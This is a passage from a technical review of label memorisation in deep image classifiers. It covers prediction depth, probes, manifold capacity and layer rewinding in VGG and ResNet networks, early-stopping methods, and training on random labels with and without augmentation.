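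Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, had earlier fitted 30-nearest-neighbour and linear probes throughout a 28-layer residual network. When all the labels were random, they found memorisation only in the last layers. Collins and colleagues, however, found that networks trained on fully random labels began to differ from the others in an early layer. Both findings can be right, because a layer's responses to a batch may become more varied many layers before images with the same label become neighbours.

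### The same image, trained on and held out

An image's prediction can settle in a late layer for reasons other than a wrong label. Baldock and colleagues distinguished some of these reasons by comparing each image's prediction depth in networks trained with and without that image.

A mislabelled image typically has a low prediction depth when it is held out of training, because the network settles early on the class the image resembles. Its depth is high when the network trains on it, because its given label conflicts with its neighbours' labels. Unclear photographs and rare subtypes, such as an unusual kind of bird, have a high depth in both cases. A high depth in training therefore doesn't identify a wrong label by itself, though the two depths together are more informative.

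Other images settle late when held out of training but early when included in it. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted this description and, with those images held out, classified them using the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 of ResNet18. The probe was 98% accurate, compared with 25% for the full network, so the later layers had evidently overridden correct early answers. This gain doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because selecting the images required knowing how easily networks learned their labels in training, which is unknown for a new image.

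### Features damaged in one block or in all of them

Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, varied the noise level and tested how useful each part of the network remained for a new task. They trained an 18-layer residual network on 100 ImageNet classes, about 127,000 images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They picked wrong classes at random for uniform noise and favoured classes that ImageNet networks tend to confuse for non-uniform noise. In other runs they kept the labels but swapped in images from outside the 100 classes.

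The network has four blocks of layers. After training, the researchers averaged each channel over its grid at the end of every block and fitted a linear probe to these averages to recognise 25 ImageNet classes the network had not trained on. If label noise had spoiled a block's features, the probe should do worse there than in a network trained on cleaner labels.

In networks that had fitted the noise, both uniform and non-uniform noise degraded only the fourth block's features, except at 80% uniform noise, which degraded the features in all four blocks. This is direct evidence that the affected depth changes with the noise level, and it is evidence against any fixed boundary between layers that extract features and layers that memorise.

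In the extreme case, the network's final accuracy on test images from the original 100 classes was only 14.1%, compared with 54.6% at 40% uniform noise and 82.9% with no added noise. The true label was still the most common one in each class, so early layers can be impaired even when some signal remains. A complete lack of signal had been a natural explanation for the early shift that Collins and colleagues found at p = 1.

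Ortego and colleagues used these probes to test the quality of the features, not to look for the given labels. A block could keep excellent features for the 25 new classes and also carry weak signals that help later layers produce the wrong labels. Ortego and colleagues also trained the networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to slow memorisation. Under ordinary training, features in early blocks may start to degrade at a different noise level.

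### Simple properties early, arbitrary labels late

A different kind of probe estimates a measurable property of the image, such as the area of a handwritten digit, from a layer's activations. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, applied such probes to a perceptron with six hidden layers. They trained copies of it on MNIST with 0% to 100% of the labels randomised.

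The first layer gave the best estimates of area, perimeter and elongation, and randomising more labels did not affect their accuracy. In deeper layers, the estimates became less accurate as more labels were randomised. Networks therefore learn simple visual properties in their early layers even when the labels are random. The same held for InceptionV3, a much larger network, trained on photographs of textures. At an early block, the error in estimating one texture statistic was 0.017 with fully random labels and 0.030 with correct ones, compared with about two million in an untrained network.

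Graziani and colleagues infer that early layers pass these simple properties on to deep layers, where the network learns the arbitrary mapping from images to labels. Their measurements support the claim about simple properties, but they leave fitting probes for the random labels at each depth to future work. If area becomes harder to estimate at layer 5, the network has reorganised or discarded that information by then. This would be expected if deep layers were rearranging images to match random labels, but it doesn't show which layers' weights link a particular image to its label.

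### From "settled late" to "stored late"

Baldock and colleagues connect their findings to an earlier claim that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize". Prediction depth supports this claim if memorising an image means that its given label wins the vote. This doesn't show that the late layers' weights store the label, because a late layer may only expose what earlier weights prepared.

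A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that, along some direction, layer 2 of a network places ordinary dogs at 0 and airplanes at 10. It places one mislabelled dog at 0.1, because training has adjusted its weights to pick out that image. Every later layer applies the same rule to every image:

x → min(2x, 10)

The ordinary dogs stay at 0 and the airplanes at 10. The mislabelled dog moves to 0.2 at layer 3, then 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, and reaches 6.4 at layer 8. This is the first layer where its nearest neighbours are airplanes, so its prediction depth is 8. But the only weights specific to this image are in layer 2. A probe that checked whether x was above 0.05 would already give the wrong label at layer 2, six layers earlier. The network also needs the doubling layers to produce the wrong output, but their weights aren't specific to this dog.

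*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* demonstrates the gap in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer was trained only on ImageNet's own labels. The researchers also gave every image an arbitrary extra label and trained a separate linear classifier, or head, to predict it from the transformer's activations. The extra labels affected only the head's weights, so the transformer can't have stored them.

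Even so, a head on the final representation predicted about 70% of the arbitrary labels. When the researchers attached a head after each block, accuracy was nearly 0% at the first block and high at the later ones, although no layer of the network had stored these labels. Training had made the deeper representations of individual images distinct enough for a linear classifier to assign almost any label to them, and the head's weights held that mapping. An increase in probe accuracy towards the output is therefore weak evidence about where the network stores anything.

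The training method can also make labels settle later, even without added label noise. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 to separate 4,096 images of horses and deer, using a very low learning rate and an error measure that stops driving weight changes once an answer is correct. The average gap between the two class scores was about 0.0002, compared with 16 under standard training, and the probes could separate the classes accurately only in the very last layers. The network was also less accurate than the one trained the standard way (69.5% against 87.6%), so it may have relied more on memorisation.

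In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) reset and retrained single layers to test their weights directly, and they reject the late-layer account. Their objection is to the claim that late layers store what is memorised, so prediction depth can still correctly measure the layer at which the given label takes over.

### How later work has used prediction depth

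Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?*, compared prediction depth with the leave-one-out memorisation score on CIFAR-100, using residual networks of several sizes. To save computation, they replaced the nearest-neighbour probes with linear ones, fitted to averaged channels so that the probes could not separate all the examples at once. The two measures correlated above 0.7 at every network size, but memorisation scores cluster near 0 and 1, whereas prediction depths have a single peak. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that a high correlation doesn't make prediction depth a substitute for the memorisation score.

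Other researchers use prediction depth to measure difficulty without considering memorisation, as in the visualisation tool of *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) treat a very low depth as a warning that a network may have found a shortcut. In one test, they trained a network on stacked pairs of pictures, each of which indicated the class, and then blanked out the top picture. The bottom picture was always a Fashion-MNIST clothing image, with an average prediction depth of 3.9. Accuracy stayed at 99% when the top picture had been a harder CIFAR-10 image (6.8), but fell to 51%, about chance, when it had been an easier MNIST digit (2.2), because the network had relied on the digit. They also extended the definition to partly trained networks, where a nearly tied vote makes the depth "undefined".

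Tools for finding labelling errors make use of the fact that memorisation takes over in the later layers. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses intermediate features because later layers are more likely to overfit. The choice of layer is a compromise, since earlier layers are more robust but contain less information about the classes.

Results from text classifiers suggest that no single choice will suit every task. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that the better a language model generalises on a task, the more its later layers contribute to memorisation, with rank correlations above 0.54. On harder tasks, memorisation involves earlier layers. Baldock and colleagues found greater prediction depths on harder datasets, which seems to contradict this, but they averaged over all images, most of them correctly labelled. On a hard task,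 an ordinary image may need more layers while the network begins to fit exceptions in earlier ones. Ortego and colleagues found damage in every block at 80% noise, which fits the same pattern.

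## The geometry of classes in VGG-16, and undoing memorisation by resetting a late layer

Collins and colleagues left open whether their single-class batches followed the true labels or the given ones. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the same mislabelled images both ways. In VGG-16 the images grouped by true label through most of the network, and by given label only in the last few layers. When the researchers reset the trained network's last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch, test accuracy returned to more than 90% of its peak during training.

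### How many features it takes to separate the classes

A layer turns 50 images of leopards into 50 points, and this cloud of points is the class manifold for leopards. Manifold capacity measures how easily flat boundaries separate such clouds. Suppose there are P classes and the layer's representation has N features. Assign each class at random to one of two sides, keeping all of its points together, and check whether a flat boundary can separate the two sides. There are 2^P ways to assign the classes. With many features nearly all of them allow a flat boundary, and with few features hardly any do. The capacity is the ratio of classes to features at the tipping point, where about half of the assignments work:

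α = P/N

Stephenson and colleagues used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with M = 50 images per class. Reaching the tipping point takes 500 features at a capacity of 0.2 and 2,000 at a capacity of 0.05.

Capacity has a floor, which follows from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. With N features, a flat boundary can typically split up to about 2N unrelated points in any way required. If the images in a group have nothing in common, the P groups are no easier to separate than P × M unrelated points. Setting PM = 2N gives

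α = P/N = 2/M = 2/50 = 0.04

If a layer has not begun to group examples by a given set of labels, the capacity for those labels should therefore be about 0.04. If every class contracted to a single point, M would in effect be 1 and the capacity would be 2.

Capacity depends on how few features are enough to separate the classes, so unlike the accuracy of a linear probe, it isn't high just because a layer is wide.

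Three properties of the clouds largely determine the capacity. All three depend on the position of the boundary, which usually touches only a few points of each cloud. For one random arrangement of the other classes, those points combine into a single anchor point, s, measured from the centre of the cloud. A random vector t represents the arrangement. Averaging over many arrangements gives the manifold radius R and the manifold dimension D:

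R² = ⟨‖s‖²⟩ and D = ⟨(t · ŝ)²⟩

Here ŝ is the direction of the anchor point, and the angle brackets mean an average. The radius is the size of the cloud that matters for the boundary, relative to the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin. The dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads. The third property, the centre correlation ρ, is the average absolute correlation between the centres of different classes. It is high when the classes lie in similar directions.

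For classes in random positions, the capacity is close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension. Unless the balls are very small, the formula for balls reduces to approximately

α ≈ (1 + R²) / (1 + R²D)

A ball with R = 1 and D = 10 has a capacity of about 0.18. Halving the radius doubles this to about 0.36, and doubling the dimension lowers it to about 0.10. Training can therefore make classes easier to separate by shrinking their clouds, flattening them, or moving their centres in different directions. Stephenson and colleagues also measured capacity directly, by searching for the number of features at which half of the random assignments worked, and the results matched the theory.

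### The same images under two labels

The main experiment used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and three dense ones, on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels permuted. The researchers drew the new labels from all 100 classes, so about 49.5% of all labels were wrong. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs or until it matched more than 99% of its training labels, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

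They then built four sets of class manifolds at every layer. One consisted of training images that had kept their correct labels, and another of test images. The other two contained the same relabelled images, grouped by given label in one set and by true label in the other, so any difference between these two must come from the grouping.

The table compares the epoch with the highest test accuracy (the best epoch) with the end of training.

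| Images and grouping | Capacity at the best epoch | Capacity at the final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled training images | Rises with depth | Much the same as at the best epoch |
| Relabelled images, by given label | Near 0.04 at every layer | Near 0.04 in early layers, then rises sharply in the last few |
| Relabelled images, by true label | Rises with depth | Similar in early layers, lower in the last few |
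| Test images, by true label | Rises with depth | Similar in early layers, lower in the last few |

By the best epoch, the network had been training on the wrong labels for some time, but its deeper layers still separated the relabelled images by their true classes. The radius and dimension of each true class's cloud of activations shrank with depth, as they did for the test images.

By the final epoch, the capacity for given labels had risen sharply from the twelfth of the 13 convolutions onward (the paper calls this layer Conv16 because it also counts pooling layers). The radius and dimension of the given-label clouds fell at the same depth. In these layers the capacity for true labels dropped below its level at the best epoch, so the last layers tangled classes that the earlier ones had separated. Up to the tenth convolution, the geometry of the relabelled images grouped by true label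 was still much like that of the correctly labelled ones.

In VGG-16, most layers at comparable depths still grouped mislabelled images by true class, which supports the suspicion that the four "memorisation" layers of the 2018 study had not yet switched to the given labels. This isn't conclusive, because the two studies used different networks, datasets and measures.

A capacity of 0.04 shows that a layer groups images by their given labels no better than chance, but it doesn't rule out that the layer weakly marks each mislabelled image and later layers amplify that signal.

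### Other networks and other noise levels

ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, gave similar results on CIFAR-100. The capacity for given labels stayed at its lower bound until the last two layers that Stephenson and colleagues analysed. They left out the skip connections, which carry a block's input around its convolutions, so they did not examine every route through the network. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ResNet-18 had memorised only some of the wrong labels after 1,000 epochs. The memorised labels also became separable only in the last two layers.

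AlexNet, an older and smaller convolutional network, took many more epochs to memorise the labels. Its capacity for the given labels rose in the last three layers, but by less than in the other networks. Even at the best epoch, the true classes became less separable in its last two layers, so a drop in true-label capacity near the output isn't always a sign of memorisation.

Memorisation began earlier in a dense network with five hidden layers, which Stephenson and colleagues trained on artificial data. Each class was a sphere of points in 1,024 dimensions, and each pair of opposite classes differed in only one direction. With half of the labels permuted, the given labels became more separable from just after the second hidden layer, so memorisation was not confined to the last one or two layers in this network. It had over 100 times as many weights as training examples, and the classes shared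 very little structure.

They varied the noise level for the three networks on CIFAR-100, from no permuted labels to all permuted, and reported results for the first, middle and last convolutional layers. At the first and middle layers, capacity for the given labels stayed near its lower bound at every noise level. Capacity for the true labels fell slightly at the middle layer when noise was high. At the last layer, test images became much less separable as the noise level rose.

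Ortego and colleagues, by contrast, found damaged features in all four blocks of a residual network at 80% noise. The slight fall at the middle layer is in the same direction but much smaller. The two studies also measured different things, since Ortego and colleagues tested whether the features were useful for recognising new classes. The capacity results cover only three layers at each noise level, so they can't show whether the switch to given labels starts earlier when more labels are wrong. The switch could move by several layers between the middle and the end without affecting either measurement.

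### Rewinding a single layer

If memorisation depends on changes to the late layers, reversing those changes should undo it. Stephenson and colleagues tested this by rewinding, which means resetting one layer of a trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch while keeping the others unchanged. They took the VGG-16 network after 1,000 epochs, rewound each convolutional layer in turn to various epochs, and measured accuracy without retraining.

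Rewinding only the last convolutional layer produced a network whose test accuracy was more than 90% of the best early-stopped network's. If the best network had scored 40%, for example, the rewound one would have scored more than 36%. Rewinding an early layer had no such benefit, and accuracy approached its final value as the chosen epoch got closer to the end of training. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) misreports this result, saying that rewinding the early layers restores accuracy.

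The three dense layers kept their final weights, which had adapted to the wrong labels for hundreds of epochs. Even so, rewinding the last convolution made the network classify most new images correctly again. The harm to test accuracy therefore depended on what the last convolution passed to the dense layers. Stephenson and colleagues plotted accuracy on the training set as a whole, which doesn't show how many of the wrong labels the rewound network still returned.

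Rewinding was also more informative about late layers than about early ones. The representations in early layers settle first, but their weights take longer to stabilise than those of late layers. Later layers adapt to the exact output of an early layer, so restoring that layer's old weights can disrupt every layer above it and damage both correct and memorised answers. Even if an early layer had helped to store the wrong labels, rewinding it would not have restored test accuracy.

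The method adapts one that Zhang, Bengio and Singer used on networks trained with correct labels in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). They found that resetting the late layers of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 to their random starting weights reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas resetting early layers was very damaging. In a 152-layer residual network, resetting a single block other than the first in each group raised the test error from 8.54% to only 8.74% on average. Resetting all the tolerant layers together did not work well, so a layer that can be reset alone with little harm may still matter when others are reset too.

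Rewinding a late layer of VGG-16 raised test accuracy, so the late training of that layer must have been doing harm. The layer may also contribute little to ordinary classification, but that would only explain why resetting it does little damage, whether or not the network has memorised anything. It wouldn't explain why accuracy rose. The result for ResNet-18 was more extreme, because test accuracy peaked when the final layer was rewound all the way to its random weights from epoch 0. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy.

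Maini and colleagues reset single layers in residual networks and found evidence of a different distribution of memorisation across layers. They warn that differences in how fast layers learn can confound rewinding.

### Why wrong labels have little effect at first

Stephenson and colleagues also asked why a network starts by learning true classes when half of its labels are random. Their answer comes from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. Let N_c(x) be the network's score for class c before the softmax. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the label in the training set. The loss splits into two terms:

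L = −⟨score of the given label⟩ + ⟨log Σ_c exp N_c(x)⟩

The first term depends on the labels and the second does not. So the gradient also has a label-dependent part and a label-independent part. For a weight that connects feature β to class a in the final layer, they are

label-dependent part = −⟨P_L(a|x) · (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩

label-independent part = +⟨P_M(a|x) · (φ_β(x) − φ̄_β)⟩

P_L(a|x) is 1 if image x has label a and 0 otherwise, and P_M(a|x) is the probability the network gives to a. The bracket on the right is how much feature β on this image differs from its average over all images.

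At the start of training, the network gives every class about the same probability, so the label-independent part is a constant times the average of (φ_β − φ̄_β), which is zero by definition. This holds for both correct and incorrect labels.

The label-dependent part of the gradient distinguishes correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. Suppose a feature responds to spots, with a standard deviation of 1 across all images and an average on leopards that is 0.5 higher than the overall average. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with half of the labels permuted, about 250 leopards keep their correct label. These images tend to push the weight from "spots" to "leopard" upwards, by 0.5 on average, so their contributions add up. About 250 other images carry the label "leopard" at random. Some have more spots than average and some have fewer, so their contributions mostly cancel,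 and their average is typically within 1/√250 ≈ 0.06 of zero. The correctly labelled images therefore have about eight times as much influence on this weight.

The influence of random labels gets weaker as the dataset grows, because the average over n random images shrinks as 1/√n. A feature that the class really shares keeps its influence. In the experiments, correctly labelled images dominated the label-dependent gradient at first, and by the end of training correctly and randomly labelled images contributed similar amounts to the total gradient.

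Liu and colleagues analysed the same loss in 2020, looking at individual mislabelled images. Training on an image of a leopard labelled "bicycle" moves the weights for "leopard" away from that image, whereas a correct label would move them towards it. They concluded that a method for preventing memorisation has to keep the influence of correctly labelled images large and neutralise the influence of mislabelled ones.

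This argument explains the order of learning in time, but not the pattern in depth. For an earlier layer, the formula also includes the sensitivity of the output to that layer's features, but the random labels still cancel, so every layer should ignore them at first. The derivation doesn't imply that early layers should keep ignoring them after the late layers have begun to memorise.

Stephenson and colleagues measured gradients at every layer and ruled out vanishing gradients, a common explanation for slow learning in early layers, for their networks. Training computes the gradient from the output backwards, and in some deep networks it shrinks at each layer until almost nothing reaches the first ones. In their networks, the gradients in the early layers became small only well after memorisation, and on Tiny ImageNet the first layer had a much larger gradient than the later ones. The early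 layers' weights kept changing, but their representations continued to group images by true class.

There is some evidence that the gradients themselves differ between layers. In AlexNet, mislabelled images made a large label-dependent contribution to the gradient in the last two layers even early in training, and on Tiny ImageNet they had a noticeable effect in the later layers of ResNet-18. But on CIFAR-100, correct labels dominated the label-dependent part of the gradient in every layer of ResNet-18 for about 150 epochs, and memorisation still appeared only in the last two layers, so memorisation can be confined to late layers without an early imbalance between layers.

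In a post about the work, also titled *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Padhy (2021) wrote that the cause of the difference between early and late layers "remains to be understood". Padhy speculated that early layers can compute only simple, nearly linear features, because they have transformed the image only a few times. Images that share a random label may have few simple features in common, so the early layers would have little to use for memorising them. This explanation fits the results for the convolutional networks, but the experiments did not test it.

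### Training the later layers for less time

Because networks memorise late in training, the simplest remedy is early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted many wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* supports early stopping with a bound on the test error of its simple model when training stops at the end of the first stage. But if late layers are harmed sooner than early ones, no single stopping time is ideal for the whole network.

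Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this in ResNet-18 in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*. They trained the network on noisy labels for a varying number of epochs, froze it up to a chosen layer, and retrained the rest from scratch on correct labels. A good final accuracy meant the frozen layers still provided useful features. When they froze the network up to a later layer, this accuracy peaked after fewer epochs of noisy training and then fell further.

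They suggest that late layers are affected more because these layers are closer to the labels and the training signal reaches them first. Distance from the labels can't be the whole explanation if the gradient reaches the early layers at full strength, as Stephenson and colleagues found, but the practical method doesn't depend on the explanation.

Their method, progressive early stopping, divides the network into parts and trains the later parts for less time. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the steps are:

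1. Train the whole network for 25 epochs.
2. Freeze everything before the fourth block, reset the fourth block and the final layer to random weights, and train these for seven epochs.
3. Freeze the fourth block as well, reset the final layer again, and train it for five epochs.

In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, where the replacement label was always wrong, this raised test accuracy from 82.6% to 85.9% at 20% label noise and from 70.8% to 75.9% at 50%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because some of the improvement may come from the different optimiser and much lower learning rate used in the extra epochs.

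Bai and colleagues then used the improved network to identify images whose labels were probably correct, which were those where its prediction matched the given label. Their strongest version continued training on these labels and treated all other images as unlabelled. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of labels redrawn, it reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for DivideMix, a leading method at the time. This version used depth less than the three-part procedure did, since it treated only the final classification layer separately. Bai and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that someone has to choose where to divide the network and how long to train each part.

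*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes a related approach of repeatedly resetting layers to random weights during training, with deeper layers reset more often. This gave no benefit on correct labels when the networks already used standard regularisation, but it helped substantially when some labels were random. It also did better than a method that does not favour the deeper layers.

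Newer methods outperform progressive early stopping. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with real human labelling errors. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, about 40% of which are wrong, progressive early stopping scores 92.7% and XMix 96.4%. On CIFAR-100N the scores are 70.4% and 74.2%. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports almost the same CIFAR-100N score for progressive early stopping, and 72.3% for its own method. The gap is larger with heavy artificial noise. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, XMix reaches 75.2%, while Bai and colleagues reported 61.6% for progressive early stopping.

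XMix briefly trains the whole network on the noisy labels, without dividing it by depth. It then selects images with a low loss, treating their labels as probably correct, and adds similar images that carry the same label. It judges similarity with DINOv2, a separate image network that learned its features without labels, so some of XMix's advantage comes from outside the noisy dataset.

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, choose a single stopping point for the whole network by counting how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and starts to rise when it begins to fit the wrong labels. Stopping at the first minimum of the count's moving average gave test accuracies within one percentage point of the best epoch in the settings they report,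 across several architectures and noise levels from 10% to 80%. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, ordinary training stopped this way scored 81.6%, against 79.9% when they set aside a tenth of the training data to choose the stopping point.

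## Networks asked to fit entirely random labels

Early stopping works because a network learns the true classes before it fits the wrong labels. If every label is random, there are no true classes to learn first, and the network has to memorise every label it fits.

Training on random labels still changes the early layers in useful ways, although in most experiments the labels themselves become readable only near the output. Collins and colleagues reported that full randomisation shifted their three phases towards the input, which seems to conflict with this.

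### Filters that match the statistics of the images

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then trained it further on 25,000 other images, with either true labels or new random ones. In one set-up, the pre-trained network learned the second set faster than a fresh network, whether the labels were true or random. Pre-training also enlarges the weights, which can speed up later learning by itself, but the advantage remained when the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round of training. The two sets had no images in common, so the network must have learned something general from the first one.

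The first layer of a network trained on random labels learns from the statistics of small image patches. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so patches differ a lot in overall brightness and very little in fine checkerboard detail. The directions in which patches vary, ordered from most to least variation, are their principal components. For 5 by 5 patches from CIFAR-10, the variance is 12.3 along the first component and 1.45 along the second.

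Maennel and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on random labels gives the first-layer filters the same principal components as the input patches. Let Σ_x be the covariance matrix of the patches and Σ_w that of the trained filters. Σ_w is aligned with Σ_x if every eigenspace of Σ_x lies inside an eigenspace of Σ_w. When the eigenvalues are all different, this means the two matrices have the same eigenvectors.

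The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose patches have only two principal components, and write a filter as (a, b). Reverse the sign of the second component in every patch and every starting filter. The first layer uses a patch x only through the weighted sum w · x, which stays the same when both are reversed. So all activations, errors and updates are unchanged, except that a filter that would have ended up as (a, b) is now (a, −b). The reversed patches and starting filters were as likely as the originals, because both distributions are symmetric and random labels don't depend on the patches. So (a, b) and (a, −b) are equally likely results of training, the average of ab is zero, and the entry of Σ_w linking the two components is zero.

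The proof assumes zero-mean Gaussian inputs, starting weights with no preferred direction, and labels that are independent of the images. Real images meet these conditions only roughly, but the filters of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 stayed closely aligned with the patches throughout training. The same happened with true labels, which Maennel and colleagues attribute to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels being nearly independent of the image's class. This gives a reason why the first layers of networks trained on different labels are alike, which Collins and colleagues had inferred only from similar areas under the curve.

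Alignment determines the directions in which the filters vary, but not how much they vary along each one. In the experiments, the filters' variance along a direction rose with the patches' variance up to a point, then fell for the directions in which the patches varied most. Maennel and colleagues suggest that the network learns faster along high-variance directions, but that training limits the very largest because they would otherwise overwhelm the rest.

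To test whether these statistics explain the faster learning, the researchers replaced the trained first-layer filters of a small network with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave almost the same advantage. A covariance matrix for filters of 27 numbers has 378 distinct entries, far too few to store thousands of labels, so the benefit came from general image statistics and not from memorised labels. The original filters may also have contained small adjustments for individual images, but these weren't necessary for faster learning on the later task.

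The researchers then built filters for three convolutional layers without training on any labels. For each layer in turn, they computed the principal components of its input and used the 16 largest as filters. The table compares these filters with ones from a network trained on random labels, by test accuracy after further training on 20,000 images with true labels.

| Layers replaced | Computed filters, 100 steps | Computed filters, 1,000 steps | Random-label filters, 100 steps | Random-label filters, 1,000 steps |
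|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% | 34% | 51% |
| First two | 37% | 56% | 37% | 53% |
| All three | 40% | 56% | 39% | 57% |

The two methods gave similar results, especially early on. The choice of components mattered a lot. Using the 16 smallest instead gave only about 15% accuracy after 100 steps, half that of an ordinary random start.

### Late layers that respond to few images

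Pre-training on random labels could also hurt. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, a pre-trained network with the same VGG16 architecture learned the second set of images more slowly than a fresh network. In both set-ups, the pre-trained network's final test accuracy on true labels was lower than the fresh network's.

Maennel and colleagues traced the slowdown to the later layers. For each unit, they measured the share of held-out images that activated it. During training on random labels, units in the later layers came to respond to fewer of these images. In the runs where pre-training hurt, activity in these layers dropped as soon as the new task began and never recovered. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient, so it stops learning and leaves the network with fewer working units for the new task. Wider layers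 reduced the harm.

A unit that responds to very few images is well suited to picking out individual ones, so this is consistent with memorisation happening in late layers. The evidence is indirect, though, because the counts come from images that the network had not memorised, and later layers also specialise when the labels are true.

### With augmentation, the encoder keeps the true classes

Most image classifiers train with data augmentation, which slightly alters each picture every time the network receives it, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring. Maennel and colleagues left it out because it provides a weak form of supervision even when the labels are random. All the altered copies of a picture keep its label, so the labels still show which copies belong together.

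Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, found that this information is enough to keep the true classes readable. Their networks consist of a convolutional encoder, usually ResNet-18, and a projector, a small dense network with one hidden layer that turns the encoder's output into class scores. They replaced every training label with one drawn uniformly at random from all the classes, and trained until the network fitted the unaltered training images perfectly. They then fitted a 20-nearest-neighbour probe to the encoder's output using true labels, and scored it on test images.

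| Dataset (ResNet-18) | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels with augmentation | True labels with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% |

Without augmentation, fitting random labels made the encoder's output worse than that of an untrained network. With augmentation, it became far better, although no label carried any information about an image's class.

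They also probed layers throughout the augmented network, using true labels for one set of probes and the random training labels for another. Inside the encoder, the true-label probes did better than before training, and the random-label probes stayed at about chance. In the projector, the random labels became readable and accuracy on the true classes fell to chance.

Without augmentation, the network began to lose the true classes well inside the encoder. After training, true-label accuracy at seven points from the early layers to the output was 34.3%, 33.5%, 30.4%, 14.9%, 12.4%, 10.5% and 10.5%. Before training, it had been between 36% and 41% at the first six points. The fifth point is the encoder's output, so the steepest drop, from 30.4% to 14.9%, came before the projector. Low true-label accuracy shows that these layers no longer grouped images by true class, but not that they had begun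 to group them by their random labels.

The augmented network shows a clean division, but the projector's design may have contributed to it. The projector adds a dense layer in which the network can memorise, and when Anagnostidis and colleagues made that layer too narrow, training barely progressed. A nearest-neighbour probe can also miss a weak image-specific signal that only the projector turns into a label.

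### Why altered copies help when the labels are random

Keeping the label fixed across related images is not enough for high probe accuracy. Anagnostidis and colleagues showed this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by replacing the altered copies of each image with 50 different photographs of the same true class, all carrying the original image's random label. The probe reached only 12.4% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for ordinary altered copies of the same images. With true labels, this "ideal" augmentation would be the most informative kind possible, and it raised the probe's accuracy from 36.8% to 82.7%.

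The 50 photographs of dogs have little in common that sets them apart from photographs of other dogs, which have other labels, so the network has to memorise them more or less one by one. Altered copies of a single photograph have much more in common, and the network can fit them all at once if it learns to ignore cropping and colour changes.

A second experiment tested whether the network could memorise every altered copy separately. The researchers made a fixed number of copies of each image and gave every copy its own random label. As the number of copies grew, the labels became harder to fit, and eventually the network could not fit them within the equivalent of 5,000 epochs. When all copies of an image had the same label, adding copies improved true-label accuracy until it levelled off. Anagnostidis and colleagues conclude that augmentation creates more examples than the network can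 memorise one by one, and so forces it to use what the copies have in common.

The algebra of the loss points the same way. For a network trained with squared error, let f_a be its output for copy a of an image, f̄ the average over all B copies, and y the image's random label. Then

(1/B) Σ_a ‖f_a − y‖² = (1/B) Σ_a ‖f_a − f̄‖² + ‖f̄ − y‖²

The first term on the right doesn't contain the label, and it shrinks as the network's outputs for different copies of an image become more alike. Methods that learn image features without labels use a similar objective. The second term contains the random label, and the network has to fit it by memorisation.

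To check whether the network had learned to ignore the alterations, Anagnostidis and colleagues divided the average distance between two altered copies of an image by the average distance between different images. This ratio was 0.87 before training. It rose to 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation, and fell to 0.68 with augmentation, close to the 0.69 for true labels with augmentation. Most of this invariance came from the encoder. They do not explain why ignoring cropping and colour should bring images of different dogs together, and leave that question to research on learning without labels.

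Neither the training loss nor the probe's accuracy improved for about 3,000 epochs, and then both improved rapidly. Someone who stopped training after a few hundred epochs would have concluded that the network could neither fit the labels nor learn useful features.

### Class separation in a six-layer network

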